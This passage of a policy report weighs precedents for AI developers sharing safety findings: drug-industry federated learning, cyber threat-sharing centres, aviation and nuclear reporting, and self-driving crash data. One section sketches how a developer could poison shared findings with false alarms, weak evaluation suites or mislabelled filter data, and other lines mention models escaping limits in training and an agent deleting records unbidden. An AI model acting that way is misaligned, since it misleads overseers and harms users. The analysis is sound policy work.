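The models could also make confident predictions for a wider range of compounds. Oldenhof and colleagues report a typical increase of 10% in this range, and the cancer review puts the median at 12%. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022), an earlier analysis during the project, found a median of 5.5%. A chemist who took part in the project's first discussions points out in a blog post, *Paper comment* (2023), that 5.5% of a million compounds is 55,000. However, most of the additional predictions were that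 a compound would be inactive, which is less useful to a company looking for drugs.

Some companies gained much more than others. According to the blog post, the highest average gains for a single company were 12.5% and 4.8% on the two tasks, roughly two to three times the typical figures. Oldenhof and colleagues show the spread without naming the companies, so readers cannot tell from their results whether the companies with the most data gained least, as the economic models of data sharing predict. Gains were larger for predicting toxicity and how the body absorbs and processes a compound. Adding more data kept improving the models, but with diminishing returns.

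The comparison with each company's own model is good evidence that joint training worked, but much weaker evidence about incentives, because the companies volunteered, public money paid part of the cost, and no similar group trained together without the encryption and audits. Oldenhof and colleagues report no attempt at poisoning, but encryption would have made a subtle attempt hard to trace to a particular company. The companies may also have had less reason to cheat than businesses that sell their models, because a better toxicity model takes few sales directly from a rival.

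### After MELLODDY, and other drug consortia

According to CORDIS, the partners planned to offer the technology to other drug companies for a fee, and expected follow-on activities to begin in 2023. Drug companies have since tried other arrangements. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes TuneLab, through which Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models in return for training them on those companies' data. The companies don't have to agree on what each record is worth, but they have to trust a competitor to run the exchange, which takes more trust than MELLODDY's members had to place in their server. The article also describes FAITE, a pilot in which five drug companies are testing federated learning for antibodies and other biological drugs.

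Hanser's *Federated learning for molecular discovery* reviews the main projects of this kind, and all the studies reported a benefit. That is encouraging, although companies have less reason to publish a joint project that failed.

Some drug companies have gone further and exchanged safety data directly. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models Trained on Proprietary Data* says that the European project eTRANSAFE shared drug safety information from more than 10,000 studies. But *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* calls a merged database of companies' private research data unfeasible because of confidentiality and intellectual property. Companies may share safety results more readily than other research data because they have often already abandoned the toxic compounds. An AI developer's safety findings usually concern a model that it is still selling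 or improving, so it may be less willing to share them.

Joining a consortium doesn't guarantee openness either. *AI and the future of pharmaceutical research* (2021) observes that in many data-sharing projects, large parts of the data drug companies donated remained confidential in some way. This is the closest the drug industry's record comes to strategic withholding, although the companies may have agreed to those limits from the start.

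### What a poisoned safety finding would look like

A drug company that corrupted MELLODDY's shared trunk would have risked damaging its own model. A developer that sends its rivals a false safety warning doesn't take that risk, because it knows to ignore the warning. In this respect, safety sharing is closer to Dorner and colleagues' theoretical model, in which participants who cheat can undo their own distortions.

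The simplest poisoned contribution would be a false alarm. Suppose a rival spends one unit of staff time checking each warning and gets a benefit worth six units if the warning is real. Checking is worthwhile as long as at least one warning in six is real. If honest developers send ten real warnings a year, a dishonest developer could make checking not worthwhile by sending more than 50 false ones. Its rivals would then waste time or start to ignore warnings, including the real ones. A single convincing false alarm could do more damage if it led a rival to delay a release.

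A developer could also share a misleading evaluation suite. The tasks might test only for forms of deception that its own models seldom show, so that its models score well and its rivals' score badly. Or the tasks might be so easy that a rival approves an unsafe model. Falsely labelled examples could make a shared filter block harmless requests and let dangerous ones through.

Developers probably have more reason to slow a rival down than to make its models dangerous. An accident at one company can hurt the whole industry, so a developer that plants a weakness in a rival's model could hurt itself too. A false alarm or an overcautious filter delays the rival and drives away customers without making an accident more likely, at least until people stop believing the warnings.

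Some findings are easy to check, such as a jailbreak that a developer can try on its own model within minutes. An evaluation suite is much harder to check, because the recipient has to work out which failures the tests would miss. Warnings about events inside another company, such as a model that escaped its limits during training, may be impossible to verify without that company's records.

Neither MELLODDY nor the experiments include a documented case of a company deliberately misleading its rivals. A real case among AI developers would be hard to recognise, because a deliberate false alarm looks much like an honest mistake and a deliberately weak test looks like an ordinary one. A pattern would reveal more than any single report, but recipients can see a pattern only if they know who sent each report. Anonymity makes developers willing to report failures, but it would also protect a saboteur.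 As a compromise, a trusted coordinator could record how often each developer's reports prove accurate, and pass warnings on with that figure but without the name. With six members, though, an unusual figure might identify the sender.

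## The record of cybersecurity information-sharing groups

Rival companies have exchanged warnings about hackers since the late 1990s, often through a coordinator that knows who sent each warning but doesn't tell the others. In 1998 a US presidential directive encouraged the industries that run essential services to set up information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs. Financial companies launched theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Electricity companies, hospitals, water utilities and others now have their own.

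### How an ISAC works

Suppose a bank discovers a fake copy of its login page that steals customers' passwords. One of its analysts sends the ISAC the page's address and a description of the emails that lead to it. The ISAC's staff check the report, add what they know about the attackers and send it to the other members, which can then block the address. Security staff call technical evidence such as the page's address a threat indicator.

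Most ISACs are non-profits that charge membership fees, usually higher for larger organisations. The ISAC for state and local governments was free while the federal government paid for it, but it began charging when that funding ended in 2025. Fees pay for the staff but do little to prevent free-riding, because a paying member can read everything others share without contributing any information itself.

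The sender decides how widely a report may be shared by giving it a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling system that security teams use worldwide. A red report is only for the people who receive it directly. Recipients may pass an amber report to colleagues and clients who need it, a green one to the wider security community, and a clear one to anybody. No technical measure enforces these labels, so compliance depends on members valuing their reputation with one another.

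Members can usually submit reports anonymously, so they cannot easily tell which of them never contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of competing security companies, addresses free-riding by requiring every member to supply a minimum amount of threat data, whereas contributing to a typical ISAC is optional.

### The 2015 Act

The US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to make sharing legally safer. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the Act exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators and defensive measures, and protects them from liability if they share indicators in good faith under its rules. Sharing is voluntary, and nobody has to act on what they receive. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) adds that the Act limits the government's use of shared information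 for regulatory enforcement, and that a company doesn't lose legal privilege over a document by sharing it. Before sharing, companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

The Act therefore makes sharing less legally risky but doesn't reward it. In the earlier example of two developers, sharing lowered a developer's payoff by 2. If half of that loss came from legal risk and a law removed that risk, a developer would still do better by 1 if it withheld. Legal protection leads to more sharing only where developers would share if not for the legal risk.

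The protections have also become unreliable. They lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap funding law then extended them to 11 December 2026, and as of early December Congress had not agreed on a longer renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will accept a long-term renewal only if it also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, a demand that has little to do with cybersecurity. The House has included an extension to 2035 in its version of the annual defence bill.

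### The government's automated exchange

The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system for receiving threat information. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) since 2016. Participants include companies, federal agencies, state governments, foreign partners and ISACs. Their computers send indicators to AIS, which removes the sender's identity and passes the indicators on in real time. The service is free, and participants don't have to contribute indicators.

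The department's inspector general audits the system every two years. The latest audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives these figures:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
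| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Two participants account for the biggest swings in the number of indicators shared through AIS. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined, and by the end of the year it had supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of a separate collection for federal agencies. The platform forwards data from multiple customers, but AIS would lose all of these contributors if the platform left.

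The yearly totals add the collections together, so an indicator that appears in two of them seems to be counted twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, an increase of roughly 40% over 2023 instead of a tenfold one. Without the federal agency's 9 million, the 2021 total would have been about 0.9 million. The other participants together therefore supplied around a million indicators a year throughout, even as their number fell, so most of those that left had probably contributed very little.

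The auditors blame the fall in participation partly on CISA, which had no adequate plan for recruiting and keeping participants. The switch to a new version of AIS may also have contributed. CISA introduced the new version in 2022 and shut down the old one in May 2023, and the number of non-federal participants dropped from 117 to 71 that year. CISA officials say many security products still don't fully support the new data format. Some of the decline may be less serious than it looks, because agencies can receive AIS data indirectly through another CISA service, and a single ISAC can pass indicators on to many companies.

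AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. The auditors asked 135 participants whether it was effective, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those the auditors interviewed called it useful. But participants who ignore AIS are also likely to ignore a survey about it, so these responses reveal little about the other 125.

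### More indicators, but not more useful ones

An indicator is useful only while attackers are still using the address or file it describes, and only to an organisation that they might attack. The total number of indicators does not show whether either condition is met. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) presents a review of the Act's operation by the inspectors general of seven federal bodies. In it, the Treasury's security centre complained that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Commerce Department said that many AIS indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant.

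The homeland security auditors, by contrast, checked 17 unclassified indicators from each of 2023 and 2024 and judged that CISA had shared them on time. Both findings can be true because the joint report counts sharing as timely if it happens in real time or as quickly as operations allow. CISA could meet that standard by forwarding an indicator within seconds of receiving it, even if the attack had happened months earlier.

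The new platform increased the federal collection in AIS from about 0.5 million indicators to 5.3 million in 2024, but federal agencies didn't take in much more. The Energy Department received 275,000 indicators through AIS that year, up from 181,000, while the Justice Department's number fell from 184,000 to 123,000. The departments may count indicators differently from CISA, but most of the additional data evidently did not reach them or did not interest them.

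CISA officials told the auditors that participants have more trouble sorting the indicators than handling the volume. A hospital wants to know about attacks on hospitals, and its security equipment may have room for only a limited list of addresses to block. AIS has no separate collections for each sector, so some participants prefer narrower feeds from elsewhere. CISA has started scoring each indicator so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones.

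Bad data also wasted recipients' time. The Treasury said that inaccurate or vague reports from its partners could overwhelm the staff and systems that process them, and the Energy Department described "information-sharing fatigue" among companies. The effect resembles that of deliberate false alarms, although none of the quality problems in the joint report involves sabotage.

### Why so few participants contribute

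Free-riding could explain the concentration of contributions in AIS, since participants receive the same data whether or not they send any. The Commerce Department, for example, received indicators through AIS but generally sent its own to CISA only as part of incident reporting. But a participant that sends nothing isn't always free-riding. Some federal agencies told CISA that they lacked the expertise to produce indicators that would be new to anyone else. Similarly, a small company whose security software blocks an attack may learn nothing that the software's maker doesn't already know.

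The two explanations call for different remedies. A minimum contribution would press free-riders to share, but it would also drive out participants that have nothing to send, or lead them to send junk. The audits count only what participants sent, so they cannot show which participants had information and withheld it.

Companies still mention legal fears after a decade of legal protection. The Justice Department says some believe that sharing could raise antitrust problems, and some expect trouble with regulators if they cooperate with law enforcement. Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2026 said uncertainty about liability was a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. Companies have an interest in stressing this explanation, since the remedy is more legal protection for them. But their lawyers may well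 advise caution, because Congress keeps letting the law that protects them expire.

Fear of legal risk cannot explain the decline of AIS, though. The Act's protections did not change between 2020 and 2024, yet the numbers of federal and non-federal participants both fell by 65%. Federal agencies don't have competitors or worry about antitrust law, so a cause that affected both agencies and companies is a better explanation.

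Poor data could have had that effect. DHS OIG (2020) and DHS OIG (2022) both found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the data it shared, even while participation was still rising. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, the auditors in 2020 attributed the problem partly to the small number of participants that sent indicators. Free-riding and poor quality can therefore reinforce each other. When few participants contribute, the shared data is less useful, so participants have less reason to stay and even less reason to contribute.

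Agencies and companies also both bear the cost of taking part. AIS is free, but participants need compatible software and staff to prepare their own indicators and sort through everyone else's. Some federal agencies told CISA that they were reluctant to spend resources on preparing data for outsiders. Quality and cost are therefore the most likely reasons that participants left AIS. Fear of legal consequences probably matters more for information that never enters a system like AIS, such as a full account of how hackers got into a company and what they took.

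### Whether the Act made a difference

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) gives the most favourable official verdict, concluding that policies and actions under the Act "positively contributed" to sharing between federal and non-federal bodies. GAO reasons that non-federal bodies had no readily available way to share before the Act led to automated tools. Yet ISACs had existed for more than fifteen years by then. The AIS figures cannot settle whether the Act helped, because they begin after it took effect.

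*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a post on the law firm blog Wiley Connect, says that organisations have shared more information over the past decade, often relying on the Act. That is plausible, but the increase doesn't show that the Act's legal protection caused it. Cyberattacks also became more common and more damaging, which would have given companies a reason to share more even under the old law.

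The two lapses look like a better test, since the protections disappeared and then returned. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. If legal protection were essential, one would expect a visible drop in sharing.

But this is one person's impression, and his organisation is unusual because its members must share to belong. The lapses were also short. Companies had reason to expect a renewal, and one Senate bill would have made the protection retroactive. The first lapse coincided with a partial government shutdown, and staff and budget cuts had reduced the number of alerts from CISA, so even a clear drop in sharing could have had several causes. To isolate the Act's effect, researchers would need monthly counts of what the same companies shared before, during and after a lapse, and a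 comparison group whose legal position did not change.

Daniel suspected that the uncertainty had discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Legal protection may therefore matter more to a company deciding whether to join than to one that already has agreements, software and habits in place. A count of current members' submissions would not show that effect.

### What differs in finance

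People in cybersecurity often cite FS-ISAC as the most effective information-sharing group. Its members have an obvious common enemy. In 2012 and 2013, attackers whom US prosecutors later linked to Iran flooded the websites of dozens of American banks with traffic. They moved from one bank to the next, so a bank that described the traffic it had received could help the next target prepare, and could expect similar help when the attackers returned. Banks also all depend on public trust in online banking.

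It probably also helps when analysts know each other personally. Those who meet at conferences and joint exercises can call each other about something they wouldn't put in a report to strangers, and they are more likely to notice when a colleague has stopped sharing. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, too many for everyone to know everyone, but it also runs smaller groups for particular kinds of firm.

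Information for a single sector is also easier to use. In May 2024, the Treasury launched an automated feed that collects indicators chosen for financial institutions. AIS participants say they lack this kind of sorting.

However, banks differ from other companies in ways unrelated to trust. Large banks can afford security teams that find things worth sharing, and since 2014 US regulators have recommended that financial institutions take part in FS-ISAC. A less wealthy sector could adopt the same rules and benefit less. *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* (Starks, 2026) reports that the head of the water sector's ISAC counts poor basic security at smaller utilities among the sector's main weaknesses. Those utilities have few warnings to offer, so a group that strictly required members to share information in order to receive it would exclude them.

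Small, closed groups don't always succeed either. Until December 2023, CISA also ran a service that gave classified indicators to a few critical infrastructure companies. CISA shared 2,315 indicators through it that year, then stopped classified sharing because the technology and staffing costs outweighed any successes. Secrecy made the information harder to use. Other agencies had a similar problem because they often couldn't move classified indicators onto the unclassified systems that needed protecting.

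Like large banks, AI developers are rich and have expert security staff, and the same hackers may attack several developers. They could probably exchange indicators of such attacks on much the same terms as banks do. Those terms would suit findings about their own models less well, because a bank's warning mostly describes what a criminal did, not a fault in the bank's own product.

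## Confidential reporting in aviation and peer review in nuclear power

Airlines and nuclear power companies have told each other about their own mistakes for decades. This is a closer precedent for what AI developers would have to do than companies warning each other about hackers. In both industries, companies began sharing this information after an accident that closely resembled an earlier near miss.

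On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the reporting system that grew out of the crash, says that the United pilots told their company, which warned all its other pilots. United had no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

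### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish people who used it. Few did, because the FAA could suspend a pilot's licence and pilots did not trust its promise. *NASA's ASRS*, an article in the pilots' magazine Aero Crew News, compares reporting to the FAA with confessing a crime to the police. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

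Anyone can report to NASA, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants. The form has a strip for the reporter's name, which NASA sends back as proof of filing. Until NASA returns the strip, an analyst can call the reporter to ask why something happened, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start. The analyst also removes anything else that could directly or indirectly identify the reporter. After that, NASA itself cannot trace the report. The FAA says the rules forbid it to ask for reporters' identities and forbid NASA to reveal them.

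Reporters also get limited protection from penalties. The FAA can still investigate if it learns of a violation in another way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter filed within ten days. The violation must also have been accidental and must not raise doubts about the reporter's competence, and the reporter must have had no other violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards those reports to the responsible agencies with the names attached.

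A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude knows that radar may have recorded it. Filing a report takes about half an hour and removes the risk of a suspension, so the pilot has a selfish reason to report as well as a public-spirited one. The selfish reason exists only because the FAA punishes violations it discovers itself. The theory of safe harbours likewise implies that they work only if staying silent carries a penalty.

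*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) describes a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the current figure at more than 10,000 in a typical month and the total since 1976 at over 2.3 million.

Most reports now come through airlines. NASA's 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*, projected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, with 107,100 forwarded by airlines. Many airlines run their own programmes, in which employees report mistakes to the company under an agreement with the FAA, and the airlines can send copies to NASA electronically. The filing puts the cost of processing the aviation reports at about $3 million a year, or $24 a report. The total is roughly a quarter of what the US government spends on its automated exchange of cyber threat indicators.

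In its 2002 paper, NASA warns that a company running its own reporting programme may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor. NASA has an interest in defending its own system, but the United near miss supports the paper's main point, that other airlines learn nothing from a report that stays inside one company.

When a report points to a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA, but it cannot force them to act. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Thirteen of the alerts concerned airports and five concerned aircraft or their equipment. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter with excerpts from reports, and a database that anyone can search.

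### Competing airlines pool their flight data

Pilots can report only what they notice, but an airliner's recorders log its speed, height, engine settings and much else throughout a flight. Airlines analyse this data to find risky patterns, such as overly fast landings. Since 2007, most large US airlines have also pooled the data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme that the FAA and the industry run together.

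Sharing safety data helps airlines find the cause of a problem by comparing their experience. An airline whose crews keep getting warnings that they are too close to the ground on a particular approach can't tell from its own data whether its training or the approach is at fault. If every airline's crews get the same warnings there, the approach is probably to blame.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the airlines' records and removes the airlines' names from the results. The airlines do not give their records to each other or to the FAA. A board with members from the FAA and the industry decides which questions MITRE may study. An airline can compare itself with the combined figures but not with a named rival. Participants agree to use the results only for safety, and federal rules limit when the FAA can use flight recordings from approved airline programmes to punish airlines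 or their employees. The airlines' safety staff also meet regularly to discuss incidents in confidence.

ASIAS therefore protects companies much as ASRS protects individuals. But in 2013, the US Transportation Department's inspector general complained that FAA inspectors had little access to what ASIAS had found. Airlines might not have joined if inspectors could see everything, but hazards are harder to correct when inspectors don't know about them.

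### Did accidents become rarer because of it?

Fatal airline accidents in the United States are far rarer than in 1976, but nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to shared reports. Over the same period, airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators, and equipment that warns pilots about high ground and other aircraft. All US airlines could learn from ASRS, so researchers have no comparison group.

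The best evidence is indirect. NASA traces several safety measures partly to its reports, including a 1981 rule that bans non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, but it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". An industry and government team credits its work with an 83% fall in the risk of death on US airlines over the decade to 2008. ASIAS can explain little of that fall because it started only near the end of the decade.

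The number of reports cannot show how safe flying is, because people choose whether to report. An area may seem to have many near collisions only because pilots there know about ASRS and readily use it. NASA says it cannot fully measure such biases, and it treats the number of reports about a type of event as a minimum for how often it happens. A tenfold increase in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots trust the system more. Counts of AI incident reports would have the same problem.

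Collecting warnings does not guarantee that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there 85 times in about three years, passing within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Voluntary reports and FAA data also showed that helicopters had triggered collision warnings in airliners' cockpits at least once a month since 2011. The authorities had this information but kept the helicopter route open until the crash.

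### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 had a precursor too. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was not damaged, because it was running at low power and the operators recognised the problem in about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both plants' reactors, urged the company to send operators new instructions. The company had still not sent them when the operators at Three Mile Island faced the same fault and made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

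A presidential commission urged the nuclear power industry to set and police its own safety standards. Before the end of 1979, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, watches operators at work, interviews them and inspects equipment. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

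INPO presents the grades to the chief executive of the company that owns the plant but doesn't publish them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives each company's grades by name. An executive with a poor grade had to face the people whose opinion probably mattered most. Nuclear operators also jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants, and it requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

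INPO also runs an exchange of operating experience. Plants report equipment failures and mistakes to it, and its staff send the important reports to all the other plants, sometimes with recommendations. Inspectors later check whether each plant has acted on them, whereas NASA has no power to check whether anyone acts on its alerts.

Inspections also make it riskier for a plant to withhold information strategically. A visiting engineer who spends two weeks there and knows from experience what usually goes wrong is more likely to notice an omission than someone who only reads reports.

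Secrecy has helped INPO get candid accounts, but it has also kept the public from judging INPO's work. A consumer group sued to see reports that INPO had voluntarily given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could keep them confidential. The court was concerned that operators would otherwise stop supplying such information.

Private criticism did not always work. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. According to Rees, INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. After the shutdown, INPO pressed the company's board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

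US reactors became more reliable, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from an average of about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. But after Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at plants, and operators gained experience. As with airlines, no group of companies stayed outside the peer review scheme to serve as a comparison.

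Peer review can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The industry had known about this kind of corrosion since the 1980s, and inspectors from both INPO and the commission had visited the plant while the damage was growing. That same year, the Japanese power company TEPCO admitted falsifying safety inspection records, although it belonged to an international association modelled on INPO. That association visited plants less often than INPO did and had no comparable link to insurance.

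### One plant's accident, every operator's bill

The title of Rees's book refers to the operators' shared exposure to accidents. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused new licences and demanded expensive changes at plants across the country. Many people turned against nuclear power in general, not just the company that ran the damaged reactor.

US law also gives nuclear operators a direct financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident causes more damage to the public than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors have to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. If a warning reduces the chance of an accident that would require the maximum contribution by 0.1 percentage points at another company's plant, it saves the sender an expected $150,000 or more for each reactor it owns. For a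 company with ten reactors, that is at least $1.5 million, not counting the avoided harm to the industry's reputation.

The operators also had little to lose by helping each other. In 1979 nearly all of them were local monopolies that sold electricity in their own territory, at prices that state regulators set to cover their costs. A company in Ohio could show one in Florida how to run a reactor better without losing customers.

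Later events suggest that information sharing did not depend on monopoly. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that compete to sell power. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors before and after the sales with reactors that utilities kept. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and some measures improved. She did not study information sharing, but her results give no sign that competition undermined it. One possible reason is that electricity is the same whichever reactor produces it, so learning from a rival's mistake doesn't give an operator a more attractive product.

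The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a body like the nuclear industry's INPO for offshore drilling, but it recognised that oil companies compete more directly than nuclear operators and worry about revealing their technology. AI developers have similar competitive concerns.

### Singapore's proposal for AI

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he compared it with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. Participating countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to record, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange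 reports. They would use the pilot to find practical problems before considering a larger scheme.

Wong's main concern was that most of what is known about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers. He said governments, businesses and other users also see serious failures and near misses, and existing reporting rules may not cover them. Some proposed AI laws would narrow this gap. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary and that exchanges would respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities.

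In September, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). On 12 October, Prime Minister Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). The pilot is much more modest, and countries could start it without a treaty or a new institution.

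The response has been friendly but vague. Finland and Norway announced further talks among experts from interested countries, but according to EconoTimes, their statement gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris that supports sharing timely information on serious incidents, including between AI companies. But Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and Singapore did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. As of early December, there is no public sign that the pilot has begun.

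Wong's plan adopts aviation's focus on near misses, but it does not yet name a neutral body like NASA to receive the reports. If each government collected reports in its own country, some governments would also be the regulators that punish developers. The European Commission, for example, enforces the EU's AI rules and signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the September statement that led to the October meeting. Companies might hesitate to report to such a body, as pilots hesitated to report to the FAA. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, signed neither the September statement nor the Paris declaration.

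### Pilots, aircraft and rival developers

ASRS works partly because pilots and crew know what happened in the cockpit and can report their own mistakes without asking an employer. If an AI model escapes its limits during training, the evidence is in the developer's logs, and the few employees who have seen it may be bound by confidentiality agreements. An AI reporting system could accept reports from individual employees, but the developer might guess who sent one because so few people would know about the event. These employees also have no licence that a regulator could suspend, so immunity would matter less to them than to pilots.

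Wong's plan avoids this problem by asking users for reports. A bank that sees an AI agent delete records without permission doesn't compete with the agent's developer, so it has less commercial reason to keep quiet. The report could still cause the bank trouble with its own customers. Users also see only what a model does for them, so they could not report a failure during training or a dangerous ability that the developer removed before release.

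Companies that design aircraft are a closer comparison for AI developers, and their reporting record is worse. Boeing learned in 2017 that a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of its 737 MAX aircraft. It did not tell airlines or the FAA until after one of the aircraft crashed in October 2018. The missing alert was not the main cause of the crash, but the case shows how a voluntary reporting system built around pilots can miss a fault that only the manufacturer knows about.

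Aircraft are also more alike than AI models. Hundreds of crews from different airlines may fly the same type of aircraft into the same airport, so a warning about either is useful to all of them. An analyst can name the aircraft type and the airport in a report without revealing who wrote it. But the details that make an AI report useful, such as how a developer trained the model and which safeguards failed, could identify the developer. Developers also replace their models often, so a model may be out of use by the time a report about it is ready for release. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and reports about those would probably be the most useful to other developers.

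The greatest difference is what the companies compete on. Airlines compete on fares, routes and service, and seldom advertise that they are safer than their rivals. They lose little by admitting that a runway sign confused their pilots. AI developers compete on what their models can do and how reliable they are, and an honest incident report may reveal both. For the same reason, developers would find it harder to accept inspections by engineers from rival companies, as at INPO. They might tolerate inspectors from outside the industry, but those inspectors would know less about how the models are built and would have no AI company of their own to take lessons back to.

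The nuclear industry's liability rule may be easier to copy than its inspections. Suppose a law made six developers share equally any damages above what the responsible company's insurance covered. After a severe accident, each would pay a sixth of the excess, so each would have a reason to warn a rival of a serious danger even if it got nothing in return. But the developer that caused the accident would also pay only a sixth of the excess instead of all of it, which would weaken its reason to be careful. The law would therefore have to charge the responsible company more than the others.

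## Self-driving car makers: interviews and compulsory crash reports

Self-driving car companies resemble AI developers more closely than airlines or nuclear operators do. They compete to improve AI systems that they train partly on their own vehicles' failures. A recording of a crash can help every company prevent similar crashes, but it also shows rivals the car's weaknesses.

### Why companies guard crash data

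Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, asked twelve people from different organisations in the industry why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. Six worked for carmakers or their suppliers, and six for organisations that specialise in autonomous driving, including a university. The researchers interviewed each person by video for 50 to 90 minutes during 2023 and sorted the answers into themes.

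All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One complained that rival companies' cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. The interviewees also thought the usual objections were manageable. Most already blur the faces of people in the street, for example, and their companies have ways to reduce the volume of data. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be partly an excuse for not sharing.

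The interviewees worried more about what crash data reveal about the company that collected them:

- **What the company considers dangerous.** One engineer's team looked for images of a person lying on the ground, because a cyclist usually ends up there after a serious collision. A rival that received the team's data could work out this method.
- **How it builds its models.** The way a company stores and labels data gives clues to its software and sensors, including prototypes it hasn't released.
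- **Where its cars fail.** At one company, staff examined every image that the model had got wrong, added similar images to the training data and tested the model again. The resulting collection records the model's past and present weaknesses.
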